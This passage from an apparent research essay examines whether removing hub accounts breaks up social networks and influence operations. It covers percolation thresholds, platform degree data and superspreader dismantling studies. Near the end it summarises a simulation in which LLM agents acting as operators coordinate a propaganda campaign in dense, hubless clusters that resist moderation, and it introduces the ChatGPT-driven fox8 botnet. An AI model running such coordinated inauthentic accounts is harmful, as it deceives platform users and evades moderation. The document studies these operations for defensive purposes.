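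For a platform that wants to remove accounts, the exact formula matters less than this long dispute might suggest. If connections are random, the threshold for random removal depends on κ, the mean squared degree divided by the mean degree, so a log-normal network has the same threshold as a power-law network with the same κ. A high κ requires only a heavy tail, meaning that very large degrees are much more common than under an exponential or bell-shaped distribution. Broido and Clauset accept that scale-free models can be useful for locating an epidemic threshold even if the real degrees are only heavy-tailed. They are more sceptical of results that need κ to grow without limit, because a closely related ratio showed little sign of doing so across 3,662 lists of degrees. Holme believes that most of his colleagues already cared more about whether a distribution is heavy-tailed than about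 whether a power law fits it.

Removing the hubs may not break up a heavy-tailed network, because the result also depends on how many links the least connected accounts have, as the previous section showed. A fit that excludes those accounts, as Broido and Clauset's does, doesn't show whether most of them have one link or at least three. A platform could therefore pass the strictest test for a scale-free network and still be very hard to break up.

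### Facebook, Twitter and Bluesky

Facebook's friendship network does not strictly follow a power law. In *The Anatomy of the Facebook Social Graph*, Ugander, Karrer and colleagues (2011) analysed friendships among all 721 million users active in May 2011. On logarithmic scales, the distribution of friend counts formed a curve instead of the straight line of a power law, and they concluded that a strict power law was inappropriate. Facebook also capped the number of friends at 5,000, which rules out a power law even under Voitalov and colleagues' looser definition, because the highest friend count cannot keep growing with the network.

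The tail was still heavy enough to make the network robust to random loss. A user with 100 friends had an average of 40,300 friends of friends, counting each person once per mutual friend. That is about 400 onward links per friend, which suggests a κ in the hundreds. Random deletion would then have to remove more than 99% of users to destroy the giant component.

Deleting the most connected users first would not have worked much better, because ordinary users had so many friends, with a median of 99 and a mean of about 190. If we assume that users below the median were spread evenly between 1 and 99 friends, Dorogovtsev and Mendes' exact condition gives a rough estimate that the network would break up once about 76% of users were removed, leaving nobody with more than 48 friends. The true counts lean towards the lower end of that range, which would reduce the estimate somewhat. Even so, Facebook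 would have had to delete around half a billion users to break up its network.

Follower counts on Twitter were far more unequal than friend counts on Facebook. Gabielkov, Rao and Legout (2014), in *Studying Social Networks at Scale*, collected 505 million accounts and 23 billion follow links by July 2012. The average account had 45.6 followers, but the median account had one, and 90% had no more than 33, so the most followed 10% held at least 70% of all follower links. Deleting those roughly 50 million accounts would have destroyed most of the network's links. The contrast with Facebook is partly an artefact, because Ugander and colleagues left out inactive users and people without friends, while the Twitter data included abandoned accounts.

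More recent data come from Bluesky, a Twitter-like platform that lets researchers download nearly everything. *Bluesky* (Quelle and Bovet, 2024) covered about five million users up to May 2024. They had a mean of 43.2 followers, with a standard deviation of 668, and the most followed account had 755,584. These figures give a κ of about 10,400, but this value depends heavily on a few accounts, and the largest alone contributes roughly a quarter of it. The fitted gamma was 1.53, below the usual range of 2 to 3. In a true power law with an exponent this low, even the mean number of followers would keep rising as the network grew, so the threshold formulas would no longer apply.

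Bluesky has since become much larger and more unequal. *The Rise of Bluesky* (2025) reports that inequality in follower counts grew strongly during the surge of new users after the 2024 US election. In *A Blue Start* (2025), Smith, Amburg and colleagues counted 39.7 million accounts and 2.4 billion follow links in October 2025.

Premise 2 therefore needs weaker wording. Twitter and Bluesky have heavy-tailed follower networks, whether or not a power law describes them exactly. Facebook's friendship network also has hubs, but it doesn't depend on them because so many ordinary users are well connected.

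### Who the hubs link to

Two networks with identical degrees can react very differently when they lose their hubs. Zhang, Small and Judd (*Exactly scale-free scale-free networks*, 2013) compared preferential-attachment networks with networks drawn at random from all connected networks with similar power-law degrees. To draw one, they started with any network that had the right degrees and repeatedly swapped the ends of two links. A swap leaves every node's degree unchanged, and after enough swaps each possible network is equally likely.

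Zhang and colleagues generated 40 networks of each type, with 2,000 nodes each, and deleted the most connected nodes first. When every node had at least two links, the evenly sampled networks were "an order of magnitude more robust" than the preferential-attachment networks. They concluded that preferential-attachment networks are fragile because of the position of their hubs, not because of the power law itself.

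The tenfold figure is ambiguous because the paper describes its measure in two ways. In the text, it is the number of nodes that must be deleted before the network splits. In a figure caption, it is the number that must be deleted before the giant component collapses. The second definition is hard to reconcile with the simulation by Albert and colleagues, whose preferential-attachment network had a minimum degree of 2 and fell apart after losing 18% of its nodes, because ten times 18% is more than the whole network. The figure therefore probably refers to the first split, which may separate only a few nodes from the rest.

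On that reading, the result casts doubt on simulations that use preferential attachment, but little on the formulas in the previous section. Those formulas assume random wiring, which is close to what sampling evenly produces.

Preferential attachment makes hubs unusually important because of the order in which nodes join the network. The oldest nodes become the hubs and are closely linked to one another. The newest nodes have the fewest links and mostly attach directly to the hubs, so little else connects them to the network once the hubs are removed.

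An onion network, by contrast, has a core of hubs surrounded by rings of less and less connected nodes, with most links running between nodes of similar degree. Schneider and colleagues had found this structure in simulations by swapping links and keeping each swap that made the network harder to break up. *Robustness of onion-like correlated networks against targeted attacks* (Tanizawa, Havlin and Stanley, 2011) explains why it is so robust. Deleting a hub harms the remaining nodes only through its links to them, so a robust network should have as few links as possible between hubs and poorly connected nodes.

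In the extreme case, each ring is almost a separate network and the outermost ring is the last to fail. If the minimum degree *m* is at least 3, the giant component survives until the fraction of nodes left has fallen to

*P*(*m*)/(*m* − 1),

where *P*(*m*) is the share of nodes that have exactly *m* links. Take a gamma of 2.6, a minimum degree of 3 and a maximum of 100. About 41% of the nodes then have three links, so the network breaks up when only 20.5% of its nodes are left, after the loss of 79.5%. With the same degrees and random wiring, the exact condition gives a threshold of about 33%.

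Hubs link to one another in both the onion and the preferential-attachment network, so links between hubs do not by themselves make a network robust. Robustness depends more on whether ordinary accounts have enough links to one another.

Facebook leans towards the onion structure. Ugander and colleagues found a correlation of 0.226 between the friend counts of linked users, where zero would mean no relationship. Well-connected people tended to befriend one another, which should make the network harder to break up than the random-wiring estimate of 76% implies. Twitter probably leans the other way, since half of its accounts had at most one follower and many people used it only to read others' posts.

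### One-way links

Facebook friendships are mutual, but a follow on Twitter or Bluesky goes only one way, so "connected" can mean two things there. A weakly connected component is a set of accounts joined by follow links, ignoring their direction. In a strongly connected component, any account can be reached from any other by moving only from follower to followed. Reposts can carry a post between any two accounts in a strongly connected component, because posts travel the same paths in reverse, from followed to follower.

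In the Twitter data that Gabielkov and colleagues collected, about 78% of accounts belonged to the largest weakly connected component but only 51% to the largest strongly connected one. An analysis that treats follows as two-way links would therefore overstate how far posts can travel.

The same researchers sorted Twitter's accounts by their relation to the largest strongly connected component, or core. The table lists the four main groups, which held 99% of all accounts.

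| Group | Accounts | Follower links received | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core | 50.7% | 98.0% | 98.1% |
| Readers, who lead into the core through the accounts they follow | 21.4% | 0.02% | 0.25% |
| Sources, whom the core reaches by following but who do not follow back into it | 5.3% | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| Disconnected | 21.6% | under 0.01% | 0.2% |

A tweet from the core could reach the rest of the core and the readers, about 72% of all accounts, if enough people retweeted it. A tweet from a reader could reach only other readers, and 96% of readers had no followers. The sources included celebrities who followed nobody. Their tweets reached the core, but no path between two core accounts ran through the celebrities' accounts, so deleting one would have taken its tweets away from millions of people without weakening the connections within the core.

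By the search argument in the previous section, an account's contribution to holding the core together is proportional to its number of followers multiplied by the number of accounts it follows. This is because a random follow link leads to an account with a probability proportional to its number of followers, and the search then continues through the accounts it follows. According to *Percolation of a strongly connected component in simple directed random graphs* (2020), a giant strongly connected component exists if the average of this product is greater than the average number of followers.

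An account with a million followers that follows ten others contributes 10 million to the sum of these products. One with 20,000 followers that follows 20,000 others contributes 400 million, or 40 times as much. A platform that deleted the most-followed accounts first would remove the million-follower account before the other, even though the other does more to keep the core connected.

One-way links can also weaken the protection against random loss. *Percolation on complex networks* (2021) points out that a directed scale-free network, unlike an undirected one, can break up well before nearly all its nodes are gone. If the number of followers an account has is uncorrelated with the number of accounts it follows, the average number of onward links equals the mean number followed, however large the hubs are. On Bluesky in 2024, that would have been about 40. With a perfect correlation, it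 would have been above 5,000. *Percolation in Directed Scale-Free Networks* reports that the two numbers are correlated in several real directed networks, so the actual average is probably between these figures. This makes little practical difference to a platform, because even 40 onward links would keep a randomly wired core together until random deletion had removed 97.5% of accounts.

Direction matters more for deleting an operation's own accounts. In May 2013, Gabielkov and colleagues rechecked a random million of the Twitter accounts. By then, Twitter had suspended 5.1% of those in the disconnected group and 1.2% of those in the core. Allowing for the size of each group, about 70% of the suspended accounts had been outside the core, where deleting them could not affect the core's connections. Many were probably spammers, and an influence operation might attract more followers. But fake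 accounts with hardly any followers, like those Linvill traced on X, would also be at the edge of the network or outside it.

### What reaches users

A network that has broken up can still deliver posts. In the previous section's example with a minimum degree of 1, the giant component disappears once the deletions remove 38% of link ends. The remaining users keep 62% of their links on average, so they would still see posts from most of the accounts they followed. They might lose more than 38% of the posts if the deleted hubs posted more often than other accounts.

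Users also see posts by people they don't follow. Failla, Mesina and Rossetti (2026), in *Out-of-Network Attention Dynamics on Bluesky*, traced 173 million likes, reposts, replies and quotes from February to September 2023. For each one, they checked whether the user already followed the author and, if not, whether an account the user followed had reposted or quoted the post beforehand.

| Possible route to the post | Share of interactions |
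|---|---|
| User followed the author | 62.3% |
| A followed account had passed the post on | 12.2% |
| Neither | 25.5% |

In the second route, a popular commentator reposts an operation's message to people who have never heard of its author. Removing real hubs would close part of this route and also remove whatever the hubs posted themselves. It would not directly affect the last quarter, which users may have found through search, replies or a recommendation feed, where software picks some posts from accounts the user does not follow.

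These are shares of engagement, so they leave out posts that people read without reacting. Bluesky's default feed shows posts from followed accounts in chronological order, so the share from accounts people don't follow is probably higher on platforms that recommend strangers' posts by default. The Twitter study mentioned earlier fits this pattern, although it also measured engagement. Nearly a third of a user's retweets in that study came from accounts they did not follow.

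Two invented examples show how much connectivity and exposure can differ. In both, a platform has 1,000 readers who all follow one popular account. Exposure is the number of times an operation's posts appear in readers' feeds.

Removing a popular account can halve an operation's exposure without disconnecting the network. Suppose 1,000 readers follow one popular account. Each reader also follows ten other readers and has ten followers among them, and a chain of follows leads from any reader to any other. The popular account shares an operation's post, which gives 1,000 views. A hundred readers find the same post on an outside website and each share it with their ten followers, which adds another 1,000 views. If the platform had deleted the popular account beforehand, the total would have been 1,000 views instead of 2,000, and all the readers would still have been connected. The result is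 the same whether the popular account belongs to a real commentator or to the operation itself.

**The network breaks up, but exposure barely changes.** The readers now form 100 groups of ten. Each reader follows the other members of their group and the popular account, which follows them back. The popular account is the only link between groups. In a week, each reader sees 20 of the operation's posts: 18 through the recommendation feed, one from a member of their group and one from the popular account. Deleting the popular account splits the network into 100 pieces, each with 1% of the readers. By the usual criteria, the platform has dismantled the network. But each reader still sees 19 of the 20 posts, so exposure has fallen by only 5%.

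The second example assumes that the popular account does not affect what the feed recommends. On a real platform it might, because recommendation systems can use follows and reposts to decide what to show. Even when users look beyond the accounts they follow, they also tend to stay close to those accounts in the follower network. Failla and colleagues found that at least 80.6% of interactions involved an author the user followed or one followed by an account the user followed. The figure would have been 22.4% if the links had been random but each account had kept the same number of them. Deleting a hub could therefore also remove some recommended posts, which would make the loss in the example larger than 5%.

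Still, much of this wider attention does not show up in the follower network. When Bluesky users interacted with an author they had not found through an account they followed, they followed that author within 30 days in only 8.4% of cases. If the author was more than two follow links away, the rate fell to 3.3%. An operation could therefore reach the same people repeatedly while its accounts gained few followers, and a ranking by followers would place those accounts near the bottom.

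The network in Clemson's *Digital Yard Signs* report used only replies, which people can see under a popular post even if the account that wrote them has almost no followers. To stop a reply from being seen, the platform can delete the account that wrote it. It could also delete the real, popular account that was replied to, but the operators could then reply to someone else.

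## Ranking accounts for removal: tests on real data

Premise 4 is that the accounts carrying an AI-driven operation are hubs. The closest tests are dismantling analyses, which delete accounts from a repost network and count the reposts that remain after each deletion. Most cover low-credibility content, meaning posts that link to websites fact-checkers have listed as unreliable. Real people post much of this content, so the results apply mainly to removing real, popular accounts. Only the test on the Israel-Hamas war, below, starts from accounts that were probably coordinated.

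The results of these analyses depend on how concentrated the reposts are, not on whether a giant component survives, so a good result would support removing hubs even if premises 1 and 2 failed.

### Originators and amplifiers in 2016

*Anatomy of an online misinformation network* (Shao, Hui and colleagues, 2018) covers the six months before the 2016 US presidential election. The researchers collected tweets linking to websites known for hoaxes, conspiracy theories and other unreliable claims, and used the reposts to build a network of 227,363 accounts. Some of the linked articles were accurate. In a sample of 50, reviewers confirmed 27% of the articles that made a factual claim.

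The researchers scored each account in several ways, two of which separate originators from amplifiers. An account's out-strength is the number of times other accounts reposted it, and its in-strength is the number of times it reposted others. The names follow the direction a post travels, out from its author and in to whoever reposts it. In the six-account example, the originator B has an out-strength of 31, and each of its three fake amplifiers has an in-strength of 10.

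None of the ten accounts with the highest out-strength was among the ten with the highest in-strength. The conspiracy broadcaster Alex Jones led the first list, which also included his website Infowars. Disconnecting these ten most-reposted accounts greatly reduced the spread of the links. Disconnecting the most prolific reposters had little effect, although many of them appeared to be bots. Part of this gap arises because thousands of people can repost one account, but a single account can make only so many reposts. Shao and colleagues suggested using out-strength to decide which accounts a platform should review first, but they did not propose suspending accounts just for being reposted a lot.

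In-strength measures activity, and an active account need not be automated, so ranking accounts by in-strength does not show whether removing bots works. A second paper on the same network, *The spread of low-credibility content by social bots* (Shao, Ciampaglia and colleagues, 2018), ranked the accounts by bot score, an estimate of how automated an account is, which the program Botometer calculates from its profile and behaviour. Deleting the most reposted accounts still worked best. Deleting those with the highest bot scores came second at reducing the number of distinct articles in circulation, but it cut reposts substantially only when about 10% of all accounts, or nearly 23,000, were gone.

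The two papers also differ on whether the leading originators were bots. Human raters in the first judged four of the ten most-reposted accounts to be automated, while Botometer, used in the second, rated the most influential accounts as unlikely to be bots. A platform using either method to tell an operation's hubs from genuine users' hubs would have made some mistakes.

The finding that amplifiers matter little is also less secure than the finding that originators matter a lot, because Twitter credited every repost to the author of the original post. If a reader sees a post only because a bot reposted it, and then reposts it too, the data link the reader directly to the author, and the bot gets no credit for the second repost. A real commentator who introduces a post to a million followers also gets no credit for their reposts.

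Amplifiers may have most of their effect early. The second paper found that likely bots were most common among the accounts that shared a viral article in the first few seconds after it appeared. They also tended to mention users with large followings, probably to get them to share the link. People reposted likely bots almost as much as they reposted other people. If early boosts lead to later reposts, deleting the amplifiers would have prevented more than the simulation shows.

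### Choosing accounts in advance

The 2016 simulations used the same data to rank accounts and to measure the effect of removing them, but a platform must choose which accounts to delete before it knows what they will post. DeVerna, Aiyappa and colleagues (2022), in *Identifying and characterizing superspreaders of low-credibility content on Twitter*, therefore ranked accounts on data from January and February 2020 and tested the rankings on the following eight months. From a 10% sample of public tweets, they extracted 2.4 million that linked to any of 738 low-credibility sources. They ranked the 47,012 accounts that had posted at least one such link in the first two months.

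They compared follower count, repost count, bot score and the h-index. Repost count is the number of reposts that an account's low-credibility posts received, which is the same idea as out-strength. The h-index comes from the study of scientific careers, where it combines how many papers a researcher has written with how often others cite them. On Twitter, an account's h-index is the largest number *h* for which it has at least *h* low-credibility posts with at least *h* reposts each.

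Suppose one account has six posts containing low-credibility content, with 12, 9, 7, 5, 5 and 2 reposts. Its h-index is 5 because five of the posts have at least five reposts, but there are not six with at least six. Another account with a single such post, reposted 10,000 times, has an h-index of only 1, despite having 250 times as many reposts in total. The measure favours accounts that repeatedly spread low-credibility content over those with one very widely shared post.

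The table shows what deleting the top ten accounts in each ranking would have removed between March and October 2020.

| Ranking | Low-credibility reposts removed with the top ten |
|---|---|
| h-index | 34.6% |
| Repost count | 34.3% |
| Follower count | almost none |
| Bot score | very little; most remained even after more than 2,000 deletions |
| Best possible, using knowledge of the later months | 38.1% |

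This is strong evidence that a few accounts were the source of much of the low-credibility content on Twitter, and that a simple count could identify them in advance. Ten accounts were about 0.003% of those active in the later months. Deleting the top 1,000 would have removed between 73% and 78% of the reposts, compared with a best possible 81%. No ranking could have caught about 13% of the reposts, because the accounts being reposted had posted no low-credibility links in the first two months. An operation that regularly opened new accounts would probably raise that share.

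Follower count did very badly at the top of the ranking, possibly because accounts with huge audiences share unreliable links only occasionally. Among the leading spreaders, accounts with more followers tended to spread more (rank correlation 0.42), but follower count is useful there only after another measure has identified the group. The evidence for premise 2 came mainly from follower networks, and the hubs of those networks are mostly not the accounts that spread low-credibility content. A platform that deleted its most-followed accounts first would lose many popular users before it had much effect on low-credibility content.

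The leading accounts also vary by subject. The journal version of *Identifying and characterizing superspreaders of low-credibility content on Twitter* notes that few of its top accounts were among the influencers earlier researchers had identified in political discussions. Differences in method may explain part of the mismatch, but a platform still could not safely reuse a list made for one campaign against another.

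### What else a ban removes

Deleting an account removes everything it posts, including harmless posts. To estimate this loss, DeVerna and colleagues selected the top 181 accounts by h-index and the top 181 by repost count, which made 250 accounts because the lists overlapped. They downloaded all the tweets that those still active had sent over three months and checked where the links in them led.

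Only 7% of links from the median account chosen by h-index went to low-credibility sources, compared with 3% for the median account chosen by repost count. The averages were higher, at 22% and 17%, because a minority of accounts shared far more of this material. The researchers prefer the h-index because it removes about as much low-credibility content while removing less other content, though at least half of the accounts it selects link mostly to other sources. Accounts that Twitter had already suspended may have shared a higher proportion of low-credibility links, but the researchers could not measure them.

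Many of the accounts were prominent and plainly real. Of those still active, 54 were mainly political, including the official accounts of the Democratic and Republican parties. Others belonged to media outlets, broadcasters and an anti-vaccination organisation. Platforms could not remove accounts like these for concealing who runs them. Some may have broken other rules, but a high ranking doesn't show that they did.

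Twitter had suspended 111 of the 250 accounts by the time of the analysis, so it had evidently found many of them objectionable too, but it rarely suspended the most prominent ones. Verified accounts, whose owners' identities Twitter had confirmed, made up only 3% of those suspended, or roughly three of the 48 verified accounts. Twitter had suspended about half of the rest. It was also less likely to suspend accounts with more than 150,000 followers than smaller ones.

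DeVerna and colleagues suspect that platforms spare prominent accounts because they fear bad publicity and political pressure. Prominent users may also be more careful to follow the rules. Either way, Twitter was not removing hubs first in 2020. It has since become X and laid off much of its moderation staff, so the suspension figures may not describe what X does now.

### Newer tests

The concentration in a few originators also appears in data from the following year. In *Predicting, Evaluating, and Explaining Top Misinformation Spreaders via Archetypal User Behavior*, Verdolotti, Luceri and Giordano (2026) used 371,586 reposts from Italian discussions of COVID-19 vaccines between December 2020 and October 2021. They ranked accounts on the first 80% of the reposts and tested the rankings on the rest.

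They also proposed a time-aware h-index, which gives more weight to recent activity. After each two-week period, it calculates an h-index for that period and averages it with the running score. An account that starts with a score of 8 and then stops posting falls to 4 after one period and to 2 after the next, while its ordinary h-index would stay at 8. The table shows the share of low-credibility reposts removed under three of the rankings.

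| Accounts deleted | h-index | Repost count | Time-aware h-index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 32.6% | 32.6% | 33.3% |
| 10 | 40.4% | 40.4% | 45.8% |
| 100 | 66.7% | 66.9% | 60.0% |
| 1,000 | 81.7% | 82.7% | 82.4% |

In Verdolotti and colleagues' own figures, the ordinary h-index and the repost count both removed more than the time-aware version at 100 deletions, which contradicts their conclusion that the older measures consistently underperform. Recent data gave an advantage for the top ten accounts, but not further down the ranking. A larger multilingual dataset gave similar results overall. These percentages are not directly comparable with those of DeVerna and colleagues, because the Italian simulation also deleted each removed account's reposts of other people's posts.

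The study also trained a model to predict how much each account would contribute. For the top ten accounts, the model relied mainly on how widely others reposted them. For accounts ranked between 100 and 1,000, it relied mostly on how often they reposted low-credibility content, and signs of coordination also became more important. So the very top of the list consists mainly of originators, and amplifiers become more common lower down, where removing an account has less effect.

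*Unmasking Superspreaders* (Kramer, Greve and colleagues, 2026) compared 27 ranking measures on tweets from 2020. The data came from the timelines of people who had used hashtags calling the coronavirus a hoax, and covered 7,043 accounts whose posts they had reposted. Measures based on average engagement per post did worst. The h-index did best when few accounts were deleted. The top seven accounts, all human, were responsible for 12.35% of the tweets, compared with 13.43% for the best possible choice of seven.

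Botometer flagged 918 of the 7,043 accounts as likely bots. Together they were responsible for about 13% of the tweets, barely more than the seven people. This strengthens the case against ranking by bot score. However, Kramer and colleagues appear to have ranked and tested the accounts on the same data, which makes the h-index look better than it would if the accounts had been ranked in advance. Twitter had also removed many conspiracy accounts before the data was collected, so the data may be missing the most aggressive bots and originators.

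Both papers use data from 2020 and 2021, before operators could easily use language models to run whole sets of personas. None of these datasets identifies AI-driven accounts. The findings on concentration therefore mostly concern people who had spent years building an audience, and an operation that spreads its posts over thousands of new accounts could look very different.

### Amplifiers during the Israel-Hamas war

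Elmas, Silva and colleagues come closer to testing an operation's own accounts in *Israel-Hamas War on X* (2026). Among 1.5 million accounts that tweeted about the war in late 2023, they found 541 whose behaviour was so similar that they were probably coordinated. These accounts formed 11 groups, some of which may have been open campaigns, such as one that spread a Quaker lobbying group's call for a ceasefire, so not all 541 should count as members of influence operations.

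The researchers examined 191 posts that at least five accounts in the same group had reposted, and judged 12 misleading. Those 12 posts drew 237 reposts from 178 coordinated accounts. The researchers then simulated deleting amplifiers in two orders.

The first ranking ordered accounts by how many misleading posts they had reposted, which assumed that the platform already knew which posts were misleading. Deleting the top nine accounts removed 18.6% of the misleading reposts, and deleting the top 30 removed 37.1%. No other choice of 30 accounts could have done better, because the ranking used the same reposts that the simulation counted.

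Each further deletion soon achieved less because none of the amplifiers was a real hub. The busiest eight had each reposted five misleading posts, while 147 of the 178 had reposted only one. From the 32nd account onwards, each deletion would remove a single repost, or 0.4% of the total. Removing half of the misleading reposts would take 60 accounts, a third of the amplifiers. In the 2020 data, by contrast, ten of the 47,012 ranked accounts, all originators, were responsible for more than a third of the reposts.

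The second ranking ordered accounts by how often they had reposted any of the 191 posts, regardless of whether the posts were misleading. Deleting accounts in this order removed far fewer misleading reposts at every stage, and after 30 deletions none of the 12 posts was fully suppressed. The busiest accounts mostly boosted advocacy rather than the misleading claims.

With prior knowledge, the simulation fully suppressed five posts, but only under a narrow definition. A post counted as suppressed once every coordinated account that had reposted it was removed. The post stayed up, and so did any reposts by other people. One false claim, that a woman abducted by Hamas had turned up alive in a Gaza hospital, received 691 reposts, 44 of them from a coordinated group. Removing the whole group would have left about 94% of the reposts.

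The five suppressed posts also seem to have come from a single group of eight accounts, which had all reposted the same five misleading posts. This matches the eight busiest accounts in the ranking. If they are the same accounts, the simulation suppressed the posts by deleting the entire group, without needing to find a hub within it.

Elmas and colleagues caution that the absolute numbers are small and that the simulation leaves out groups whose accounts pasted the same text into their own posts. That omission matters for AI-driven operations because, if a model writes a separate post for every account, there may be few reposts to count and no obvious originator to remove.

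### Would somebody else have posted it?

All these simulations delete an account's past reposts and assume that nobody else would have posted the same thing, so they can overestimate the effect of removal. If other accounts would have replaced half of the 34.6% that DeVerna and colleagues attribute to the top ten, the real reduction would have been 17.3%. The simulations can also underestimate the effect, because they leave in place any posts that other people may have written after seeing one from a deleted account.

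Which error is larger probably depends on whether the hubs removed are real commentators or the operation's own originators. A well-known commentator's followers may be interested mainly in that person, so a stranger posting the same link would get less attention. An operation's originators are easier to replace, especially if a model writes their posts and the same amplifiers can boost any account. The results for real commentators therefore probably overstate what a platform could achieve by removing an operation's originators.

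The 2016 study offers a partial check, because it counted distinct articles as well as reposts. An article disappeared from the simulation only if no remaining repost linked to it. Removing the most-reposted accounts also reduced the number of distinct articles the most, so some articles depended on a few accounts. But the data cannot show whether other accounts would have shared those articles if the usual sources had been removed.

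Bak-Coleman, Kennedy and colleagues (2022), in *Combining interventions to reduce the spread of viral misinformation*, built a model in which removing an account can affect what other people post later. They fitted it to 10.5 million posts about false or misleading stories from the 2020 US election. For each story, the model works in steps of five minutes:

1. It adds up the followers of all accounts that have just posted about the story and takes the logarithm of the total.
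2. It adds the result to a score for the story's visibility, which fades over time.
3. It uses that score to predict how many posts about the story will appear in the next five minutes.

Deleting an account with many followers lowers the story's visibility, which reduces the number of later posts by others. But the story can continue without that account, because the model tracks the story independently of who posted it first. The model uses follower counts but not data on who follows whom, so it cannot show whether the deletions would break up the network.

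The first test removed 1,504 accounts that had disappeared from Twitter by late January 2021, after the attack on the US Capitol. The paper reports a 30% reduction in posts about the stories but gives a range of 10.2% to 22.7% for the same estimate, so at least one of these figures must be wrong. Even 30% would be a small reduction for removing 1,504 accounts, given that DeVerna and colleagues attributed over a third of reposts of low-credibility links to ten accounts. The two results are not directly comparable, though, because the election model included every post, repost and reply about a story, whoever had started it.

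Bak-Coleman and colleagues also simulated a three-strikes rule, under which the platform bans an account when it takes part in a third false story. The rule cut posts by 12.7%, with a range of 2.3% to 23%, when it applied only to verified accounts. When it applied to all accounts above a follower cutoff, it had a pronounced effect only if the cutoff was as low as about 10,000. The researchers conclude that bans alone would have to remove tens of thousands of users to be effective.

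Smaller measures worked better in combination. One package kept the 1,504 accounts off the platform and applied the three-strikes rule to verified accounts and those with more than 100,000 followers. It also assumed that prompts to think before sharing would reduce the spread of misinformation by 10%. The platform would make 5% of the stories slightly less visible after two hours and remove a fifth of those after four hours. Together, these measures cut posts by 53.3%. The prompts alone would have cut them by 26.4%, so the bans account for only part of the reduction. A stricter package, with a cutoff of 50,000 followers and faster action on more stories, cut posts by 63%.

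The three-strikes rule counts reposts as well as original posts. Otherwise, a large account could keep boosting small, disposable ones without getting a strike. The rule would therefore also apply to real commentators who repeatedly pass on an operation's false stories. A commentator who did so only once, like A in the six-account example, would keep their account.

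## Coordinated clusters that have no hub

The rankings in the previous section worked because a few prominent accounts received a large share of all reposts. An operation can spread the work evenly across its own accounts so that none of them is a hub, in which case premise 4 fails. If those accounts are also densely linked, messages can take other routes after one is deleted, so premise 5 fails too. In this section, "hub" refers only to the operation's own accounts, not to the real, popular accounts that may pass its messages on.

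### A star and a cluster

Suppose an operation runs ten accounts. In a star, one originator writes every post and the other nine accounts repost it. In a cluster, all ten accounts write posts, and each reposts what the other nine write.

| | Star | Cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Linked pairs of accounts | 9 | 45 |
| Links of the best-connected account | 9 | 9 |
| Links of every other account | 1 | 9 |
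| Linked pairs after one deletion, best-connected first | 0 | 36 |
| Linked pairs after three deletions | 0 | 21 |

In the ten-account star, nine accounts repost what one originator posts. Deleting the originator leaves them with nothing to repost until the operators give them a new one. In the ten-account cluster, every account is linked to every other, so all ten tie in a ranking by degree. If the platform deletes any three, the remaining seven are still fully linked, with 21 links among them.

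How many outsiders the cluster still reaches depends on who follows each account. If every account has 100 followers of its own, deleting three of the ten cuts the audience from 1,000 people to 700. If all ten have the same 100 followers, the same deletions leave the audience at 100, though those people see fewer posts. If one account has 910 followers and the others have ten each, deleting that one account removes 91% of the audience, even though it has no more connections in the repost network than the others. So a platform would also have to check follower counts before concluding that a cluster has no hub.

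Deleting accounts reduces a cluster's fake popularity faster than its reach. If each of ten accounts posts once and the other nine repost it, the cluster produces 90 reposts. Seven accounts produce only 42, so deleting 30% of the accounts removes 53% of the reposts. That could matter on a platform that uses repost counts to rank posts, but deleting any three accounts has the same effect, so ranking the accounts by their connections doesn't help.

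Some real operations are star-shaped, with accounts arranged around a hub. In the pro-Chinese network that DFRLab described, most of the 165 bots each served a single originator. Do operations run by AI agents tend to have this structure too?

### Ten AI operators in a simulation

*Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Ye and colleagues, 2025) simulated a platform similar to X with 50 agents, all running on the language model Llama 3.3 70B. Ten agents were operators instructed to promote a political candidate and spread a campaign hashtag. The other 40 played ordinary users, with profiles based on real Twitter accounts. Half of these users leaned towards the campaign's politics and half leaned against.

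The researchers varied what the operators knew. In one version, the operators knew the goal but not which other accounts shared it. In another, they also had a list of their teammates. In the most structured version, they also reviewed their results every five rounds and proposed strategies, which a separate agent condensed into five for the whole team.

The table describes the network of comments and reposts among the ten operators. Density is the share of all possible links that exist. The clustering coefficient measures how often two accounts that are both linked to a third are also linked to each other. Reciprocity measures how many links run in both directions.

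| | Goal only | Teammates known | Collective planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Clustering coefficient | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Reciprocity | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| Share of operators' reposts that went to teammates | 0.82 | 0.96 | 0.94 |

Ten accounts have 90 possible one-way links, so a density of 0.89 means that about 80 of them existed. The average operator had links to eight of the other nine accounts. The maximum is nine, so no operator could have far more links than average. In number of links, this cluster was almost identical to the one in the example.

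The network may have been less even when measured by number of reposts. Density counts a pair of accounts as linked however often they interact, so it would not reveal an operator whose posts the others reposted far more than anyone else's. The agents had a reason to produce such an operator, because one of the five strategies they settled on was to boost posts that were already doing well. One agent even named two teammates whose posts deserved this treatment. Orlando and colleagues do not report how many reposts each operator received, and they did not delete any operators to see what the rest would do.

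The paper concludes that telling agents who their teammates are is nearly as effective as letting them plan together. The two versions have almost identical density and clustering, but they differ more in the campaign's success with ordinary agents. Ordinary agents reposted each operator post an average of 0.75 times when the operators knew only the goal, 1.02 times when they knew their teammates and 1.19 times when they planned together. Knowing the teammates therefore accounted for about 60% of the increase from 0.75 to 1.19.

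It is also unclear what the agents were told. The main text says that they received no guidelines on how to coordinate, but an appendix says that the prompt naming their teammates added "explicit instructions for coordination". Part of the effect may come from those instructions rather than from the names.

The simulation was also very small, with 50 accounts and three 50-round runs of each version. Each agent could receive up to 100 recommended posts per round, so the operator agents were very likely to come across one another. On a real platform, agents that knew only the goal might never come across their teammates, but whoever runs the operation can easily solve this by giving them a list of names.

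Ballon (2026) reports in *USC Study Finds AI Agents Can Autonomously Coordinate Propaganda Campaigns*, a University of Southern California article, that the researchers later expanded the simulation to 500 agents and found consistent results, but gives no figures for those results. If the number of operators grew in proportion, to 100, a density of 0.89 would require each operator to interact with about 88 others, which is much more demanding than interacting with eight. The trend across the three versions could easily hold at that size even if the densities were far lower.

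### The fox8 botnet

A real example suggests that a network can lack hubs and still be far less dense than that. In *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, Yang and Menczer (2023) studied 1,140 Twitter accounts that appeared to use ChatGPT to write their posts. They named the network fox8 after one of three suspicious websites it promoted. It posted mostly about cryptocurrency, so it was probably closer to commercial fraud than to a political influence operation. But unlike OpenAI's and Anthropic's reports on influence operations, the paper includes data on which accounts followed which.

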